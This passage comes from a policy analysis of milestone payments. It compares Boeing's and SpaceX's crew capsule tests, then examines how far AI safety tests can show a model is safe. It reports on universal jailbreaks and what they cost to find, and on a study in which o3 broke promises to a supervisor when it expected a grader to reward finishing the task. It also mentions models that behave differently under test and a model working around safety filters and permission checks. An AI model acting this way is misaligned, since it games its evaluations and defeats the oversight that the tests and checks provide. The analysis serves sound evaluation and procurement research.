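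If a month's delay costs Anthropic $150 million, six weeks would cost it about $200 million, the most the Pentagon had offered. Anthropic chose the delay itself and could reverse that decision, but a law or contract could hold it to a delay after its priorities changed. The delay may also achieve little while rivals carry on. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

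## What Boeing's and SpaceX's flight tests show about rushing

Starliner is a fairer test of withheld payment than any current government purchase of AI. NASA was the only customer buying flights on the capsule, the development work alone was worth $2.2 billion, and Boeing took more than two years to repeat a failed flight. If the prospect of going unpaid makes a company careful, it should have made Boeing careful. A careful company would look hard for faults before any flight tied to a payment, and after a failure it would find the underlying cause before flying again. Boeing did some of this, but in 2024 it launched two astronauts on Starliner even though thrusters had failed on both earlier flights.

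### Boeing's uncrewed flights

Boeing first sent Starliner into space in December 2019, without a crew. Soon after leaving its rocket, the capsule had to fire its engines to reach the right orbit. But it had read the time from the rocket too early, so its clock was wrong and the software did not start the burn on time. According to NASASpaceflight (2026), the thrusters then fired far more than planned and used up much of the propellant, and ten of them failed. Starliner never reached the space station. NASA classed the flight as a "high-visibility close call", its term for a serious near-accident.

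Boeing had tested the flight software in separate stretches instead of simulating the whole mission from launch to docking. It acknowledged in 2020 that a longer simulation would have revealed the clock error. In January 2020 it recorded a $410 million charge, mainly to pay for another uncrewed flight. If a failed flight costs $410 million, each percentage point added to the chance of success is worth about $4 million, probably more than a longer simulation would have cost. Boeing's engineers seem to have believed that the shorter tests were adequate, so a bigger penalty would have helped only if it had made someone doubt that.

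Boeing then chose to repeat the flight at its own expense, before NASA had decided whether to require it. In an update on its review of the flight, NASA said it wanted to study Boeing's plan for correcting the faults before deciding, and that it also planned to interview Boeing's employees about workplace culture. The repeat is the best evidence in Boeing's record that a company on a fixed price will pay for more testing after a failure, though Boeing may have expected NASA to insist.

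Boeing planned its second attempt for August 2021, but during the countdown 13 of the 24 valves controlling the oxidiser (the chemical that lets the fuel burn in space) stuck closed. Boeing called off the launch, took the spacecraft back to the factory and replaced the whole service module, which holds most of the thrusters. The capsule reached the station in May 2022. In 2023 Boeing also postponed the crewed flight after finding weak parachute fittings and flammable tape.

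Boeing was thus willing to accept long delays when it found a fault that plainly endangered a flight, but it was less thorough about faults that the spacecraft had survived. Three more thrusters failed on the 2022 flight, even though the clock worked. Isaacman later wrote that the investigations of both flights often stopped at the direct cause of a fault or accepted the fault as an unexplained anomaly, and that some of the diagnoses were wrong. The clock error may have made it easier to stop at the direct cause in 2019, because it readily explained why thrusters had been overused.

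### The crewed flight of 2024

Starliner launched with astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on 5 June 2024, after several delays and with a known helium leak. As it approached the station the next day, five of its 28 thrusters failed, by Payload's count. The capsule could no longer move forward, and the crew could no longer fully control its position and direction. Controllers and crew got four of the thrusters working again and docked. Backing away or returning to Earth at once might have made the thruster problem worse, according to the investigators' report, as described in The Space Review's *We failed them*.

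Tests before the 2019 flight had suggested that the thrusters might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them for, meaning beyond the temperatures at which testing had shown they worked. But NASA accepted the risk of thruster trouble on the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". Engineers have since looked at two effects inside the thrusters: oxidiser arriving as a mixture of liquid and gas, and a Teflon seal deforming. In February 2026 Isaacman said the root cause was still unknown, WLRN (2026) reported.

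NASA and Boeing therefore flew a crew earlier than the safety evidence warranted. Whether this was unsafe rushing also depends on their reasons, which the flight data cannot show.

### What failure cost Boeing

By early 2025 Boeing had lost just over $2 billion on Starliner, almost as much as NASA had agreed to pay for developing and testing it. The $410 million charge after the first flight was about a fifth of that loss. The government bore some costs too. Isaacman put the cost of the 2024 mishap at about $200 million, a hundred times the threshold for NASA's most serious mishap category, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

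Boeing's losses averaged about $33 million a month over the five years after the first flight. That is only a rough guide to the cost of waiting, since the losses include a whole extra flight. If another failure would also have cost $410 million, then by the earlier formula, a month spent investigating the thrusters would have paid for itself by raising the chance of success by about eight percentage points.

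A company that knew its thrusters were overheating might well have expected that much from a month's work, but one that thought it had already dealt with the problem would have expected almost nothing. Boeing appears to have been closer to the second, so even a loss several times larger might not have persuaded it to wait.

The losses led Boeing to correct the clock error and repeat the flight. But the thruster faults persisted through a $410 million charge, a second uncrewed flight and two more years of preparation. The losses may also have added to the pressure to finish, because Boeing had to keep paying its team until NASA certified the capsule. No public evidence shows that a Boeing manager pressed for the crewed launch for that reason.

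### SpaceX's explosion and certification

SpaceX successfully flew its Crew Dragon capsule to the station without a crew in March 2019, nine months before Boeing's first attempt. In April, SpaceX was preparing the same capsule for a test of its escape system when the capsule exploded during a ground test of the escape engines. Nobody was hurt. Oxidiser had leaked through a valve into the helium lines, and when the system came up to pressure, the oxidiser struck a titanium valve hard enough to ignite it. SpaceX replaced the valves with discs that stay sealed until high pressure bursts them.

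The March flight had not revealed this fault. A buyer that paid SpaceX for that flight would have paid for a successful test of a capsule that exploded a month later. SpaceX found the fault because it also tested the engines that a normal flight never uses.

SpaceX had a second serious problem that month, when all three parachutes failed in the drop test described earlier. It switched to a stronger parachute design and kept testing. It completed its in-flight escape test in January 2020, launched its first two astronauts that May, and received NASA's certification in November. Crew Dragon had flown 12 crewed missions to the station under the programme by 30 September 2026, according to NASA OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026).

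The explosion happened during a demanding ground test that SpaceX ran before a flight it had to pass. The test revealed a fault that could have killed a crew, and SpaceX redesigned the system. Supporters of withheld payment could cite this as an example of what they predict, but any competent company would fire the engines before such a flight, whatever the payment terms. NASA also paid for some of the extra parachute tests, so the fixed price was not the only funding for safety work.

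SpaceX had other reasons to make the capsule safe. Private customers wanted to fly on it, including Isaacman, who made two flights before joining NASA. After a fatal accident, SpaceX would have lost their business as well as NASA's. AI developers have many private customers too, but those customers can start using a model the day it is released, which also gives developers a reason to hurry.

### What the investigators heard

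In February 2025, NASA set up an independent team to investigate Boeing's crewed flight. The team studied the technical failures and interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to engineers, about how NASA and Boeing had made decisions. NASA published the 312-page report in February 2026. Many of the technical details are blacked out, partly at Boeing's direction, but the section on management has fewer redactions.

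The team finished its report in November 2025, a month before Isaacman took office, so its findings on Boeing probably don't reflect any bias he might have as a former SpaceX passenger.

The investigators identified three root causes:

- NASA's hands-off approach early in the programme left it without enough knowledge of the spacecraft to accept it as a service.
- Boeing did too little systems engineering, the work of making a spacecraft's parts function together, and so its design let the thrusters operate outside their qualified range.
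- The programme's wish for two successful suppliers led it to accept more risk.

They did not list the payment terms as a root cause, although the hands-off approach came with NASA's decision to buy a service instead of managing the spacecraft's design itself.

The clearest evidence of rushing is the schedule. In the five years before the crewed flight, the programme spent 41 months, about two-thirds of the time, within six months of a planned launch. The date kept slipping, usually by a little. This can discourage thorough work even if nobody orders a shortcut. A thruster redesign that needs a year looks impossible when the launch is four months away, so engineers choose a smaller repair. If the launch then keeps slipping by three months at a time, they may spend more than a year on small repairs without ever seeming to have time for the redesign.

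Isaacman said that more than 30 scheduled launch attempts had caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". He also said witnesses described a belief that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. Those managers worked for NASA and would not have lost a milestone payment if the flight had failed or been late. Withholding payment from a supplier does not relieve this pressure on the buyer's staff, who can be as eager as the supplier to see a product pass.

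Some staff felt that NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The contract put the burden of proof on Boeing, which had to meet NASA's criteria before it could collect a payment or win certification. But in the meetings, managers at NASA and Boeing presented the data so optimistically that some interviewees took it for lobbying, and one compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill".

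While the astronauts were at the station, technical teams said they had too little time to evaluate data before the next meeting. Managers published no agendas, so people attended every meeting in case it was the one that decided how the crew would return. Interviewees also recalled yelling. Scientific American reported that people from outside Boeing and the crew programme felt particularly excluded.

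The records of the thruster tests and launch dates support the interviewees' account that the programme moved ahead with a known problem. The interviews alone would be weaker evidence, because people interviewed after a failure may remember more doubts than they expressed at the time and have reason to blame someone else.

### What the auditors added

The June 2026 audit by NASA OIG, which questioned the early payments to Boeing, also found that NASA had been too confident in the company at the start because it had long experience of spaceflight and was using components that had flown before. NASA therefore accepted unrealistic launch and test schedules from Boeing. The auditors also blamed the pressure to keep to those schedules for the flight's poor performance, according to *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*.

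NASA had no firm date to measure the delays against. It normally sets a cost and schedule baseline for a major project, and must report to Congress when it expects an important milestone to slip by six months or more. GAO's review of the agency's largest projects, *NASA* (2026), notes that Commercial Crew followed its own rules and never set a baseline. A series of short delays could therefore add up to years and never trigger that report.

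The auditors also found that NASA had not used its limited right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator. NASA therefore never fully analysed failures that occurred during training, before the crew flew. The contract was not to blame, because the right NASA had negotiated would have let it examine those failures.

An agency buying AI could make the same mistake by negotiating access to a developer's internal test results and then having nobody with the time or knowledge to read them. NASA may now find supervision harder, since it lost about 4,000 civil servants in 2025, nearly 22 per cent of its workforce. The auditors advised it to concentrate hiring on skills the crew programme needs, and recommended that companies give NASA access to their simulator tests whenever hardware or software changes.

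NASA took 21 months to classify the 2024 flight as a serious mishap. The auditors attributed the delay to ambiguous rules, whereas Isaacman blamed concern for the programme's reputation. Ambiguity probably does not explain the whole delay. NASA's most serious category covers damage of $2 million or more and, with some exceptions, any unexpected loss of controlled flight. Starliner had lost control near the station, and the cost was about a hundred times the threshold.

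NASA's delay in declaring a mishap left the crew programme to investigate itself at first. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety panel, said that declaring one soon after docking would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide how the crew returned.

### Why Boeing and SpaceX got different results

The two companies worked under the same type of contract, so the payment terms alone cannot explain why SpaceX succeeded and Boeing did not. They differed in several other ways:

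| | Boeing | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | New capsule on another company's rocket | Developed from a cargo capsule already in service, on its own rocket |
| NASA's supervision | Lighter | Closer |
| Certification | Not yet | 2020 |

Boeing's engineering most directly explains the faults. Its design allowed the thrusters to overheat, and its tests missed the clock error. SpaceX also had the easier task in some respects. It had been flying cargo to the station since 2012, and it built both the capsule and the rocket. Boeing bought its rocket from United Launch Alliance, and the clock error arose where one company's software took information from the other's.

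Light supervision explains why NASA did not catch the faults earlier. *Space Sunday* (2026), a post on the blog modemworld.me, says the auditors found that NASA concentrated on SpaceX, the newcomer, and trusted Boeing's established methods. If so, the company that NASA watched more closely did better. But Zimmerman argues on his blog, Behind the Black, that Boeing itself was at fault and that tighter supervision of every company would punish the good ones too. SpaceX's record does not settle the disagreement, because SpaceX was both more closely watched and, on this project, better at engineering.

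NASA's wish for two suppliers helps explain what happened later, but it cannot have caused the thruster design, which was already causing problems before NASA had certified either company. After 2020, NASA had one working American capsule and wanted another. According to Aerospace America, investigators said this wish at times overrode concerns about Starliner's faults.

The fixed price could still have contributed to Boeing's decision to settle for small repairs, because the same terms can affect two companies differently if one is making money and the other is losing it. SpaceX could expect a series of profitable flights once it passed. Boeing was paying for its own delays with no certification date in sight, and an expensive design change would have added to its losses. This explanation is plausible, but NASA also accepted the repairs, and it was not paying for the delays in the same way.

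The record only weakly supports the claim that withholding payment makes companies careful. It shows more clearly that a very large potential loss did not make Boeing find the cause of a fault it had underestimated. There is also little evidence that the payment terms caused the rush, since the best-documented pressure was on NASA's managers.

### What comparison would settle the question

Boeing and SpaceX differ in experience, supervision and design, so comparing just these two companies cannot isolate one cause of their different results. A better comparison would need several companies building similar spacecraft under equal supervision. Half would be paid only if they passed, and the other half would be paid the same sum for carrying out agreed tests, whatever the results. Investigators could then count how many faults each company found before its first official attempt, and how many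 it fixed by correcting the underlying cause.

No agency will buy enough capsules to run an experiment on payment terms, but NASA could learn something about their effect from its own records. If withholding payment encouraged preparation, Boeing should have tested more before milestones with large payments than before similar ones with small payments. Outsiders cannot check this because NASA keeps the payments for individual milestones secret. An agency buying AI could run a better experiment by varying the payment terms across many small purchases, and it could see results within months.

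NASA's Orion capsule, which NASA buys largely on cost-plus terms, offers a partial comparison. It carried a crew around the Moon and back in April 2026. It also accounts for about $3.5 billion, or almost three-quarters, of the $4.7 billion in overruns on NASA's major projects. The government paid for that overrun, whereas Boeing paid for most of Starliner's. So NASA has flown crews safely under both kinds of contract, and has had long delays under both.

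The lunar landers are more like Commercial Crew, because NASA is buying them at fixed prices from private companies. Auditors praised that approach in 2026 but worried about the crew's safety, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*. The planned uncrewed landings will not fully test the landers as they will later fly, and NASA had not made sure that SpaceX's lander would meet the requirement for manual control. Boeing and SpaceX similarly left capabilities out of their first uncrewed Commercial Crew flights.

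NASA has let a second supplier go in its spacesuit program. In 2022 it hired Axiom Space and Collins Aerospace to develop competing spacesuits. Two years later, NASA and Collins agreed to remove Collins's orders because the company could not meet the schedule for a demonstration at the space station. NASA has had only one spacesuit supplier since then, and has struggled to have suits ready for the station and for its 2028 Moon landing. This helps explain why its managers were so reluctant to lose Starliner.

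### How NASA protected the crew

In August 2024 NASA decided that the astronauts Wilmore and Williams would not return on Starliner. Boeing had said publicly that the capsule could bring them home safely. NASA had reviewed the flight data and run thruster tests on the ground at White Sands in New Mexico, but it still could not predict well enough how the capsule's thrusters would behave. Starliner landed empty that September after 93 days in space, on a mission planned to last 8 to 14 days. The astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

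The empty capsule landed successfully, so the astronauts would probably have survived the journey. But a thruster on the crew module failed on the way down, after the earlier failures on the service module. That left only one thruster to control movement in one direction. The investigators concluded that anyone aboard would have died if it had failed too. NASA was right, on the evidence it had, to refuse to bring the astronauts home in the capsule.

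NASA could refuse to bring its astronauts home on Boeing's spacecraft without showing that Boeing had missed a milestone or broken the contract, and it could have refused even if it had already paid Boeing in full. It did need another way to get them home, which SpaceX provided.

NASA had the same power in June, but it accepted the thruster risk and let the launch go ahead. By August the thrusters had failed in flight with a crew aboard, which made it much harder to argue that the problem was under control. An agency using an AI model could likewise reserve the right to stop using it at any time, regardless of what it owed the developer. But if its staff felt they had to prove the model dangerous first, they might use that right only after something had gone wrong.

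In February 2026 Isaacman set a stricter condition for Starliner. NASA will not fly another crew on it until engineers have understood and corrected the causes of the failures and fully qualified the propulsion system. The uncrewed cargo flight is now due in January 2027 (Emily B, 2026, *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*) and will reuse the crew module from the 2019 and 2024 flights.

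## Whether passing a test shows that a model is safe

A flight test has a physical task, a known environment and a visible outcome. Starliner had to reach the space station, dock and come home. Engineers knew a good deal about the conditions it would meet, and they could see thruster failures in the flight data. But a successful flight did not guarantee that a capsule was safe. SpaceX's capsule exploded a month after its successful test flight.

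Testing an AI model gives weaker evidence of safety than testing a spacecraft. Testers try a few hundred or a few thousand requests, but users will make millions of others that nobody has listed. The results can also be disputed, because somebody has to decide whether a chemistry answer would have helped a poisoner, or whether an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) misunderstood an instruction or ignored it. A model may therefore pass because it is safe or because the testers missed a fault.

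The same test can also give different results when repeated. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that, in more than 500 runs of 14 frontier models, an agent often produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could also make an agent fail. If an agent handled a task safely 70 per cent of the time and its developer could take a one-trial test three times, the agent would have a 97 per cent chance of passing at least once.

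NASA's main safety limit was a 1 in 270 chance of losing a crew. To show by flight tests alone that its risk was below that limit, a company would have needed about 800 flights without a loss. Engineers instead calculated the risk from what they knew about how each part could fail. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate how often a model will misbehave, so they depend much more on tests.

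### Tests that a contract could name

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes several kinds of test for dangerous capabilities, which the institute has used on more than 30 systems. One compares a model's answers to over 280 open-ended biology questions with those of people with doctorates, who scored 38 per cent. In another, the model writes laboratory instructions, which graders mark out of ten. In the most realistic studies, novices attempt a task with or without a model's help. In one, non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure as people who had only the internet.

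A contract could require models to score no higher than the experts. But by 2025 the best models were beating the biology experts by up to 60 per cent, so they would all fail. An agency probably wouldn't want a model that passed, because much of the knowledge that could help someone poison people is also useful in hospitals.

Developers therefore use these tests largely to decide how strong a model's safeguards need to be. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. On a test of running online influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive,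 partly because the test seemed to have become too easy. A payment tied to either finding would have depended on Anthropic's own judgement.

The UK AI Security Institute normally repeats each task ten times to average out chance variation, but repetition does not correct for a tester's lack of skill. Its staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one model, which raised the model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. If a developer were paid for a low score, a less skilful tester would make the model look safer.

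A jailbreak is a technique that gets past a model's protections, and a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so a developer whose model had to withstand every attack might never be paid. A more realistic pass mark would be a minimum amount of effort needed to break the protections. Experts needed 10 minutes to break one system's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of another system released six months later.

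The nonprofit FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker using its automated toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 could be broken for $58 across every field tested and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. A contract could require that a universal jailbreak cost at least $10,000 to find, and anyone with the toolkit could rerun the test. However, the estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

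Tests by human experts are harder to repeat and to interpret. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a failed attack is informative only if the same team would usually have broken a weaker model. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model's safeguards are weak. If the team breaks 90 per cent of weak models and 10 per cent of strong ones, a failed attack cuts that chance to 10 per cent. If the team instead breaks 85 per cent of strong models, a failed attack cuts it only to 40 per cent. A buyer could check whether the team can break weak models by first having it attack one with known weaknesses. The buyer should also count an expert's hundred connected attempts as one trial, since each attempt builds on the last.

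Anthropic tests its models' conduct with an automated audit that scores misbehaviour across many invented situations. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 and better than Claude Mythos 5. If a contract had required it to behave no worse than an earlier model, it would have failed if that model was Opus 5 and passed if it was Mythos 5. An absolute limit, such as overstepping permissions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions, would avoid that problem, but the government and the developer would have to agree on what counts as overstepping.

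Unsafe behaviour may also be too rare for a test to catch. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of responses. At that rate, a test of 300 responses would have at most a 3 per cent chance of including any such case.

Most of these tests have no agreed method that an agency could copy. NAAIMES, a network of government institutes with ten members, including the UK and the US, published a guide called *Best Practice* (2026) that covers automated tests, largely of capabilities. The guide leaves out safeguard tests, conduct tests and tests of agents. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge".

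### What a clean result proves

If a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 per cent and n is 300, that chance is about 5 per cent. Testers who see no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, but not how far below.

To find how many clean trials would rule out a given rate, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

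n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 ÷ p

The number of failures to expect in use is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sets out. The table combines the two for a model with a million uses a day, with the trial numbers taken from Kaur:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures a day at that rate |
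|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 10 |

A model that passed 300 trials might therefore still fail up to 10,000 times a day. At five minutes per result, a person would need about 25,000 hours, or some 14 years of full-time work, to check the 299,572 trials in the last row. Software can check faster but makes mistakes. If it missed half of all failures, the true failure rate could be twice the rate in the table.

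How much these numbers matter depends on the type of failure. Ten rude replies a day are a nuisance. For help with weapons, the failure rate applies only to requests for that help. If one in 100,000 of a model's million daily requests is a serious attempt to get it, the model receives ten such requests a day, and with a 1 per cent failure rate it would help someone about once every ten days. A determined attacker can also improve the odds of success by trying repeatedly.

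A rule that allows no failures will sometimes deny a developer payment for a good model. Suppose the contract requires a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and the model's true rate is 1 in 10,000. The model would have a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. The agency could get the same assurance by running about 6,300 trials and allowing two failures, and the good model would then fail the test only about 3 per cent of the time.

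The arithmetic also assumes that the developer takes the test once. A model that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of passing a 300-trial test, but a 22 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A contract should count the failures from every attempt, though a developer that has repaired its model will reasonably ask to restart the count.

Real tests often provide less evidence than their number of trials suggests, because testers write many versions of the same prompt. If 300 prompts come from 30 templates, and answers to the same template have a correlation of only 0.1, the test provides about as much evidence as 158 independent prompts. Even if the model passed every trial, its true failure rate could still be nearly 2 per cent.

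Test prompts may also differ from what users ask. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how well the tests represent real attackers. Still, a model that shows no failures on one kind of request could fail often on another.

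Developers' published results often leave out the numbers a buyer would need for this calculation. In nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both the number of failures and the number of trials. Without the number of trials, a buyer cannot use a reported 0 per cent in the formula. Reported zeros can also mean different things. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited a selection of them and found that OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task, whereas Anthropic's counted tasks on which the model had up to 30 attempts each.

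All of this concerns failures that testers know how to recognise. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses kinds that nobody has seen yet. It builds on a method naturalists can use to estimate the chance that the next animal they see will be a new species. Suppose testers run 1,000 sessions and see eight kinds of failure, four of them only once. The naturalists' method estimates a 4 in 1,000 chance that the next session will show a new kind.

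Li and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit on that chance. The limit stays valid even if testers check it after every session and stop as soon as it is low enough. A contract could pay for testing until the limit fell below, say, 1 in 1,000. Finding a fault would lengthen the test but would not cause the model to fail, so the developer would have less reason to hide one. The contract would still need a separate rule requiring repairs. Somebody other than the developer should decide whether a failure is new, because the developer might argue that it was another case of an old one. The limit covers how often new failures will appear, but not how much harm they might do.

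### How payment could weaken the test

Payment can shift a developer's effort towards the tested dangers, as described earlier. It can also make the test less accurate, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model on them. NAAIMES warns that a model may score higher than it would on unseen material even if it has only trained on questions in the same format. For example, a model might learn to refuse a request in the test's wording but answer it when someone translates it or puts it in a story.

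The training process can cause a similar problem even if nobody has seen the test. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer hopes the model will learn to do what people want, but it may learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right things, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it has learned.

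*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate the two. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that favored one behavior and users or developers who wanted the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy then did what its own grader favored, the model was responding to what it had learned about the grader.

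The researchers first used harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, before any safety training. On average, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Their responses to conflicts between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

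They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, although it could not finish its task without it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Later version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's summary, describes the same pattern in a second honesty test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports.

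The researchers checked the method by training three other models to please a known party (the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. It also gave a much higher reading for a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on its tests. Højmark and colleagues tested mainly programming tasks, and they could not rule out that an unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one side. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and the results do not show how o3 behaved after safety training.

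If a model on sale behaved like the later version, an honesty test could be badly misleading. The model might break its promise 9 per cent of the time when it expected honesty to earn a good score, but 87 per cent of the time in work where it expected a reward for finishing. Repeating the test would only measure the 9 per cent rate more precisely. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can tell a test from real use and may behave differently in each.

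A government payment that depends on passing a test would give the developer a reason to build graders that resemble the test, and to keep training the model until its scores were high enough. Developers already do a lot of this kind of training for commercial reasons, so it is uncertain how much worse a payment would make the problem.

### Making the test harder to game

Keeping the questions secret is the simplest protection. The UK institute writes its own science questions and withholds the details of its most sensitive tests. FAR.AI also held back some of its attacks. In 2026 NIST began offering to test models on hidden data in a sealed-off environment, though its first tasks involve image analysis and developers take part voluntarily.

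The agency could keep the test questions secret and still follow the milestone rules, which require a contract to describe what counts as success. The contract could name the dangers to be tested for, the number of trials and the pass mark without including the questions. But a developer that runs the model on its own computers may see the questions during the test, so the agency would need new ones for each attempt. Secret questions also do little about a model that has learned to give the kinds of answers graders reward on tests in general.

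A contract could also have the test run by a party that the developer does not choose. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself, although outside testers contributed. Kaur argues that better statistics cannot remove a developer's conflict of interest, and wants independent evaluators to judge whether a test's design supports the developer's claim. These evaluators would need enough skill and access to bring out what a model can do, and somebody would have to pay them.

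The agency could also pay for a documented safety argument, often called a safety case, instead of a score. The developer would set out how the model might cause serious harm, why it believes this is unlikely, and what evidence supports each step. It might argue, for example, that the model could not sabotage its work without the monitors noticing. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is organised along these lines. It covers how harm could come about, how training was monitored, how well the model can keep secrets, and whether training had spoiled the evidence.

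A written argument that the model is safe is closer to how NASA assessed the risk to its crews, and a reviewer could reject an argument that rested on 300 clean trials. But persuasive writing can hide a weak case, as optimistic presentations did before Starliner's crewed flight. A written argument is also hard to tie to a milestone payment, which requires a result that the government can readily verify. An agency could pay for any argument that covered every agreed topic and disclosed the unfavourable evidence, whatever it concluded. That would remove a reason to hide bad news, but the developer would earn the same for a dangerous model as for a safe one.

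### What could carry a payment today

The testing work is the easiest thing to specify. A contract can require a developer to run named tests, report every attempt with the number of trials and failures, and hand over the records. An agency can check whether the developer has done all of this, and developers' public reports leave out much of this information.

Resistance to known attacks is also specific enough to be a condition of payment. FAR.AI built a minimum standard from defences that developers already use, and suggests it as a requirement for public purchasing. A model that falls short has a weakness that other companies have shown how to fix, so its developer would have little reason to call a withheld payment unfair. But FAR.AI warns that passing is "not a certificate of safety", since stronger attacks may still work.

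Agencies could also tie payments to tests for frequent, easily recognised failures in their own work. Suppose an agency buys a chatbot to answer questions about benefits, and fears that it will reveal one person's records to another. The agency could plant invented records and have software search every reply for them. Because software can do the checking, even 299,572 trials might be affordable. The agency would know what its users ask, so it could choose realistic questions.

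Passing a test is weak evidence that a model won't cause a rare disaster. Kaur calculates that for harms rarer than about 1 in 70,000, a buyer would learn little from even 100,000 clean trials, and argues that other evidence has to support the decision. Judgements about whether a model could replace a weapons expert are too uncertain to determine whether a company gets paid, and a model that is honest during testing may not be honest when it works unsupervised. An agency worried about these dangers would have to rely on its right to refuse the model, as NASA did with Starliner's return flight.

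## What a government accepts when the software keeps changing

NASA certifies one particular spacecraft design. According to NASA's *Crew Transportation Technical Management Processes* (2015), the company documents the hardware, the software, the processes for building and flying the spacecraft, and the conditions under which the certification holds at the certification review. Under NASA's *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2022), a company that later changes any of these must certify the change before the next flight, and NASA must approve its evidence.

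Rockets with long records go through the same review. *NASA Assessing SpaceX's Falcon 9 Changes*, by Carreau and Machi, describes NASA and SpaceX checking modifications to a Falcon 9 before a planned crew launch to the space station. NASA also wanted each rocket's design to stabilize before certifying the system. In January 2018, Patricia Sanders, the chair of NASA's safety panel, told a House hearing that the agency planned to require seven launches in a stable configuration, according to Main Engine Cut Off's *NASA's Launch Vehicle "Stable Configuration" Double Standard* (2018).

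AI models change much faster. During 2026 Anthropic went from Claude Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and OpenAI's leading model went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 and then GPT-6.2. An agency that spent three months testing one of these models could easily have finished after its successor came out. Developers also retrain models without renaming them, so an agency might not notice that its model had changed.

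A test result applies only to the version tested. An agency that pays for safety therefore needs a procedure for re-acceptance, which means deciding again whether to accept a system after it has changed.

### Which changes can undo a test result

An AI service has several parts besides the model, and either the developer or the agency can change them:

| What changes | Example | Test results it can undo |
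|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer retrains it or substitutes a newer one | All of them |
| Safeguards | The developer loosens a filter to reduce needless refusals | Resistance to jailbreaks and misuse |
| Instructions | The developer tells the model to finish tasks without asking questions | Conduct, such as staying within permissions |
| Tools | The agency lets the model send email or run code | Dangerous capabilities, and conduct as an agent |
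| Connected data | The agency adds personnel files | Privacy, and resistance to commands hidden in documents |

The developer or agency places these written instructions before every conversation, and users normally don't see them. Changing them takes minutes and doesn't alter the model itself, so an earlier test of what the model knows about pathogens would still hold, but a test of whether it asks permission before deleting files might no longer be valid.

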